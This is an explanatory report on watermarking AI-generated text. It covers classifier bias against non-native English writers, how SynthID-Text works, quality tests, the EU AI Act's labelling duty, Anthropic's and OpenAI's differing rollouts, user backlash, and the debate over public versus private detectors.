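The best-known evidence of unfairness in AI detection concerns classifiers. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) reports a test of seven classifiers, including OpenAI's, on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the classifiers labelled about 61% of the essays as AI-generated, and nearly all the essays were flagged by at least one. The classifiers made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

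The likely cause was vocabulary. Many classifiers treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share flagged fell to about 12%, even though an AI had now edited them.

A later study suggests that better classifiers can avoid this bias. Jiang and colleagues (2024), at the testing organisation ETS, built their own classifiers from a large sample of essays for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. They reported nearly perfect accuracy and no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. Their tools and essays differed from those in the study by Liang and colleagues, so their results do not show that the commercial classifiers tested in that study are unbiased.

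Watermark detectors score word choices using a secret key rather than judging style, so neither result applies to them. People who have never seen the key have no way to favour high-scoring words, whether they are writing in their first language or a second. A watermark detector with a true false-positive rate of 1% would be expected to flag about one of the 91 TOEFL essays, compared with about 56 for the average classifier.

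A writer's style could affect the rate of false flags if the detector mistakenly counts repeated phrases every time they appear. If a writer uses a stock phrase ten times, one chance match would count as ten. Writers who use a narrower range of phrases might then be falsely flagged more often. Sander and colleagues avoid this by scoring each combination of a token and its preceding words only once per text.

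OpenAI's statement expressed worry about people who write English as a second language, but BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* described them as "non-English speakers". On the separate question of watermarking text in other languages, Li told 樊 that textGrain should in principle work in any language, but that settings tuned for English, including the entropy budget, need adjusting for Chinese.

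The stigma that OpenAI feared for people who did use ChatGPT could still fall unequally. If someone drafts a report in Spanish and asks ChatGPT to translate it into English, the whole report carries the watermark because the model chose every word. A native speaker who asks ChatGPT for the argument and then writes the report unaided produces text with no watermark, despite having borrowed more of the thinking. Li concedes that textGrain cannot distinguish AI-written text from human writing that AI polished. If readers treat both as written by AI, second-language writers will bear more of the stigma.

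A study could measure that harm by comparing how often detectors flag permitted uses of ChatGPT by native and non-native speakers, and then testing whether readers think less of the flagged work. OpenAI cited research on this in 2024 but does not appear to have published it.

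## What happened once companies began to watermark text

Google began watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024, the same year OpenAI said it was still considering its own method. Google DeepMind described the watermark, SynthID-Text, in the journal *Nature* that October and reported a test on nearly 20 million live responses.

SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament, as Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) explain in *Watermarks Without Verification*. The program draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities and uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each a pseudorandom score. Candidates compete in pairs, and the one with the higher score advances to the next round. Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "overcast" or "grey", and the program draws two candidates. If "overcast" has the higher score, it wins unless both draws are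 "grey", so its chance is 75%. With half of all keys, "grey" has the higher score instead, so each word is still chosen half the time when averaged over all keys. More rounds make the watermark stronger. To test a passage, the detector recomputes the scores and averages them.

### Quality

For the live test, Google used a watermarked model to answer some Gemini requests and compared how often users gave the answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. It found no statistically significant difference, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

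Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran the comparison itself and published only aggregate results. Google also used a setting that preserves the model's probabilities, so equal quality was mathematically expected. The test was still worth doing because a real product can go wrong in ways that a theorem about single answers doesn't cover. The result supports OpenAI's finding that watermarking did not make ChatGPT's writing worse.

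The ratings can't show whether people would leave a chatbot if others could detect their use of it. Users rated individual answers without knowing which were watermarked. A student who would stop using Gemini if teachers could check essays had no reason to give a helpful answer a thumbs-down. To test whether detection would drive users away, Google would have had to tell one group that others could detect their text, then compare its use of Gemini over the following months with that of a group that hadn't been told.

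Nemecek and colleagues ran their own quality test on two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 questions, they generated one watermarked answer and two ordinary ones, changing only the random seed between the ordinary two. The watermarked answers differed from the ordinary ones no more than the ordinary ones differed from each other. Another language model, acting as judge, rated most pairs as ties and otherwise picked watermarked and ordinary answers about equally often.

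They also had the models solve 364 programming problems, ten times each. With Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of the unwatermarked ones. With Llama, the figures were 60.7% and 63.8%, a small drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. The method is neutral only on average over keys, so the drop may be due to the particular keys used, but the experiment can't show that.

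The watermark was hard to detect in code. The detector ranked a marked program above an unmarked one only 55–57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and more than a quarter of Gemma's or Llama's programs were identical with and without the watermark. This supports doubts about Aaronson's claim that code has plenty of entropy, at least for short programs. Few of these programs were long, though, and a detector would have much more code to analyse if a coding assistant wrote thousands of lines.

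### The law now covers text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty covers text as well as images, audio and video, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright*. Providers had until 2 December to make older models comply, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported.

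A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet the duty. It accepts watermarking as one technique and commits signatories to providing a means of detection. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a law firm's guide, adds that the Code applies to text longer than 200 tokens and requires terms of service that forbid users to remove the mark. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, a simple SynthID-Text detector found only 39% of marked 200-token prose passages at a 1% false-positive rate, and under 60% at 400 tokens. A better detector might find more, but a company could mark every text the Code covers and still be unable to recognise many of them.

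About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, had signed the Code by August. OpenAI's wording was more guarded. In June, its *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) announced "support" for the Code and asked that its application stay "flexible enough to reflect the limitations of current techniques". By 31 July, the company had "endorsed" the Code in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which also referred to OpenAI's "commitments" under the Code and promised to extend the company's marking to text as standards and tools matured. Nemecek and colleagues list OpenAI as a signatory.

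American rules would not have led either company to watermark text. The White House commitments of July 2023 were voluntary and did not cover text watermarking. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect the same week as the EU rule, is binding and carries penalties of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. But it applies to images, video and audio, not text, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

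For customers in Europe, the EU duty also weakens the argument from competition, provided that regulators enforce it.

### Two ways of complying

Anthropic and OpenAI answered the same law with very different releases.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 2026 | 5 October 2026 |
| Chatbot and coding tools | Marked worldwide | Marked for eligible users in the EU |
| Developers using the API | Marked by default | Marked only if the customer switches it on |
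| Who can use the detector | Eligible organisations, in a private preview | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Anthropic's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, and users cannot turn it off. The company says it marks text everywhere because it does not "yet have a durable way to scope it by region", and that it will keep looking at other approaches. So the worldwide scope was at least partly a technical convenience. It also helps detection, because a reader in Paris can't tell whether a text's author used Claude in France or in Canada.

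OpenAI limited textGrain by region. Rijo reports that it told users it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch" and that starting in the EU would give it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". API customers in any country could switch the watermark on for some models from the first day, which OpenAI said let them decide how it fitted their own legal duties. Those duties can be substantial. Barnes & Thornburg advise that a company which builds a vendor's model into its own branded chatbot is very likely the "provider" of that chatbot under the Act. Such a company gets marked text from Claude by default, but with OpenAI's models it has to know that it needs the watermark and switch it on.

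The regional limit also means that textGrain does little about students copying essays from ChatGPT, the problem that dominated the 2024 debate. American students get unmarked text unless OpenAI extends the watermark beyond the EU.

By early December, Anthropic had carried out most of its plan for marking. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models whose text carries the watermark in the company's own products, including several released well before the law applied. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable when a developer changes temperature or two related settings that control word choice. Detection had moved more slowly. In August, Anthropic had planned a free API that would let users and third parties check text themselves, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Business Insider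 reporting. By December, the detector was open only to groups such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, and to some businesses that needed to check their own Claude output. Anthropic says it plans to widen access.

The state of OpenAI's rollout is less clear. On 5 October, the company promised to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU "over the coming weeks", but it did not define in its documents which users or output were eligible. A Japanese company's explainer (Timewell, 2026) described the rollout's status on 6 November as "EU-first, rolling out". OpenAI does not appear to have since announced that the rollout is complete.

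### Did users leave?

From August until at least October, Anthropic's Claude watermarked its text and ChatGPT did not. This was similar to the situation OpenAI had asked about in its 2023 survey, but with the roles reversed. In that survey, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark "and a rival didn't".

Dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions over the watermark, and Business Insider interviewed four of them, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026). One was Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy and had been paying for a plan that starts at $100 a month. He said he was moving to other tools, including Grok. He feared that his own writing would carry the mark even if Claude had only translated it or corrected its spelling or citations, which could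 cause trouble in places with strict rules on AI.

He was right about translation but had less to fear from a spelling check, which leaves little room for the watermark. Gizmodo noted that other users openly wanted to hide their AI use from clients or teachers who expected human work. OpenAI's staff had worried about this reaction, and making the watermark more accurate would not remove it.

Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no rise in cancellations since the announcement. Gizmodo wrote that people often announce on X that they are quitting an AI service, and that some who complained in August also cited a news story about the past business practices of the chief executive's wife. A few dozen posts is a small number for a company that already had 300,000 business customers in September 2025.

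This is weak evidence against the fear of a mass departure. Anthropic made its statement within days of the announcement, when many customers had probably not heard of the watermark and few outsiders could check for it. The survey also asked about using a chatbot less, which people can do without cancelling. Anthropic's statement was only about cancellations, so a test would need figures on how much people used Claude before and after.

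The most prominent complaint online was about quality, especially that a watermark must damage code, although Google's results on quality had been public for almost two years. Users also suspected that the mark secretly identified them, a concern OpenAI had not listed among its reasons for caution in 2024. Anthropic denies that its mark identifies users, and the published version of SynthID-Text carries no message about the user. But a company could give each customer a different key and trace a text by checking which key matched, and Nemecek and colleagues note that no outside test could rule this out. A program advertised as able to strip the watermark received more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

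Nemecek and colleagues blame the reaction on secrecy, arguing that people assume the worst about a system they can't inspect. They want Anthropic and its rivals to release matched samples of watermarked and unwatermarked text, disclose their settings and let accredited auditors examine how they manage keys. This would probably calm the disputes about quality and surveillance, but it wouldn't help a freelancer who doesn't want clients to know they used AI.

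Lawyers were calmer. Barnes & Thornburg told companies that the watermark might not matter much to most of them, but that it did not fulfil their own duties. A business that publishes AI-generated text on a matter of public interest in the EU generally has to label it visibly, unless a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A grammar check does not count as review. Teachers, whose needs had been central to the 2024 story, received little attention in the reporting on Claude's watermark.

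### Who should be able to check?

Neither company has given the general public a text detector. OpenAI cites "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Its tool for approved users reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and does not reveal the user or the conversation.

OpenAI treats images and audio differently from text. Anyone can upload an image or audio file to its public verification page, which looks for signed metadata and a watermark. OpenAI says the page draws no firm conclusion if it finds neither, because both can be lost. The company could word a text result just as carefully, but it learned from its 2023 classifier that people rely on such results despite warnings. Text is also easier to alter than an image.

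A public detector increases the risk of false accusations, because many of the texts people check will have no watermark. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence required should depend on the use, with a legal finding requiring stronger evidence than an internal warning. A company can't enforce that distinction once its detector is public, but it can set a strict threshold for everyone.

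Keeping the detector private also has drawbacks. A teacher outside an approved institution can't check an essay, and neither can a student who wants to contest a result. Nemecek and colleagues object that the company calibrates the detector, decides who may use it and settles disputes about it, so a person it wrongly flags cannot appeal to anyone else. Before the Journal's report, *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) warned that a provider with a private detector could quietly sell unmarked text to favoured customers. The paper conceded that publishing the detection method would not prevent such sales, but argued that the public would no longer have to trust the provider's word that a given text was marked.

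*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and the University of Maryland, tested the usual argument for keeping detectors secret, which is that a cheat with access to one could keep editing until the mark disappeared. It compared attackers who had no detector with attackers who could see a yes-or-no verdict or the score of every token. Access helped attackers remove the mark only when they wanted to change few words. Those willing to reword the whole text could already remove it without a detector, and with less damage to the writing.

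With a public detector, a forger could rework a human text until it tested as AI-written, then use it to discredit its author or the AI company. But the forger had to change the wording, so an author who had kept the original could show what had happened.

Milis and colleagues propose splitting the watermark between two keys. The company publishes a detector for one and keeps the other secret. An attacker who edits with the public detector's help shifts only the public half of the signal, and the company can test for the resulting imbalance. In their experiments, this test identified much of the forgery. The scheme partly meets Aaronson's wish for a watermark with a public and a private key, but it does not make forgery impossible, as he wanted. They write that no cryptographic design is yet robust, fast and publicly checkable at once.

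Because of the split, the public detector uses only part of the signal, so it needs longer passages to reach the same confidence. It would let a teacher or student run a first check without applying for access. If they suspected tampering, they would still have to ask the company to test the text with the second key.
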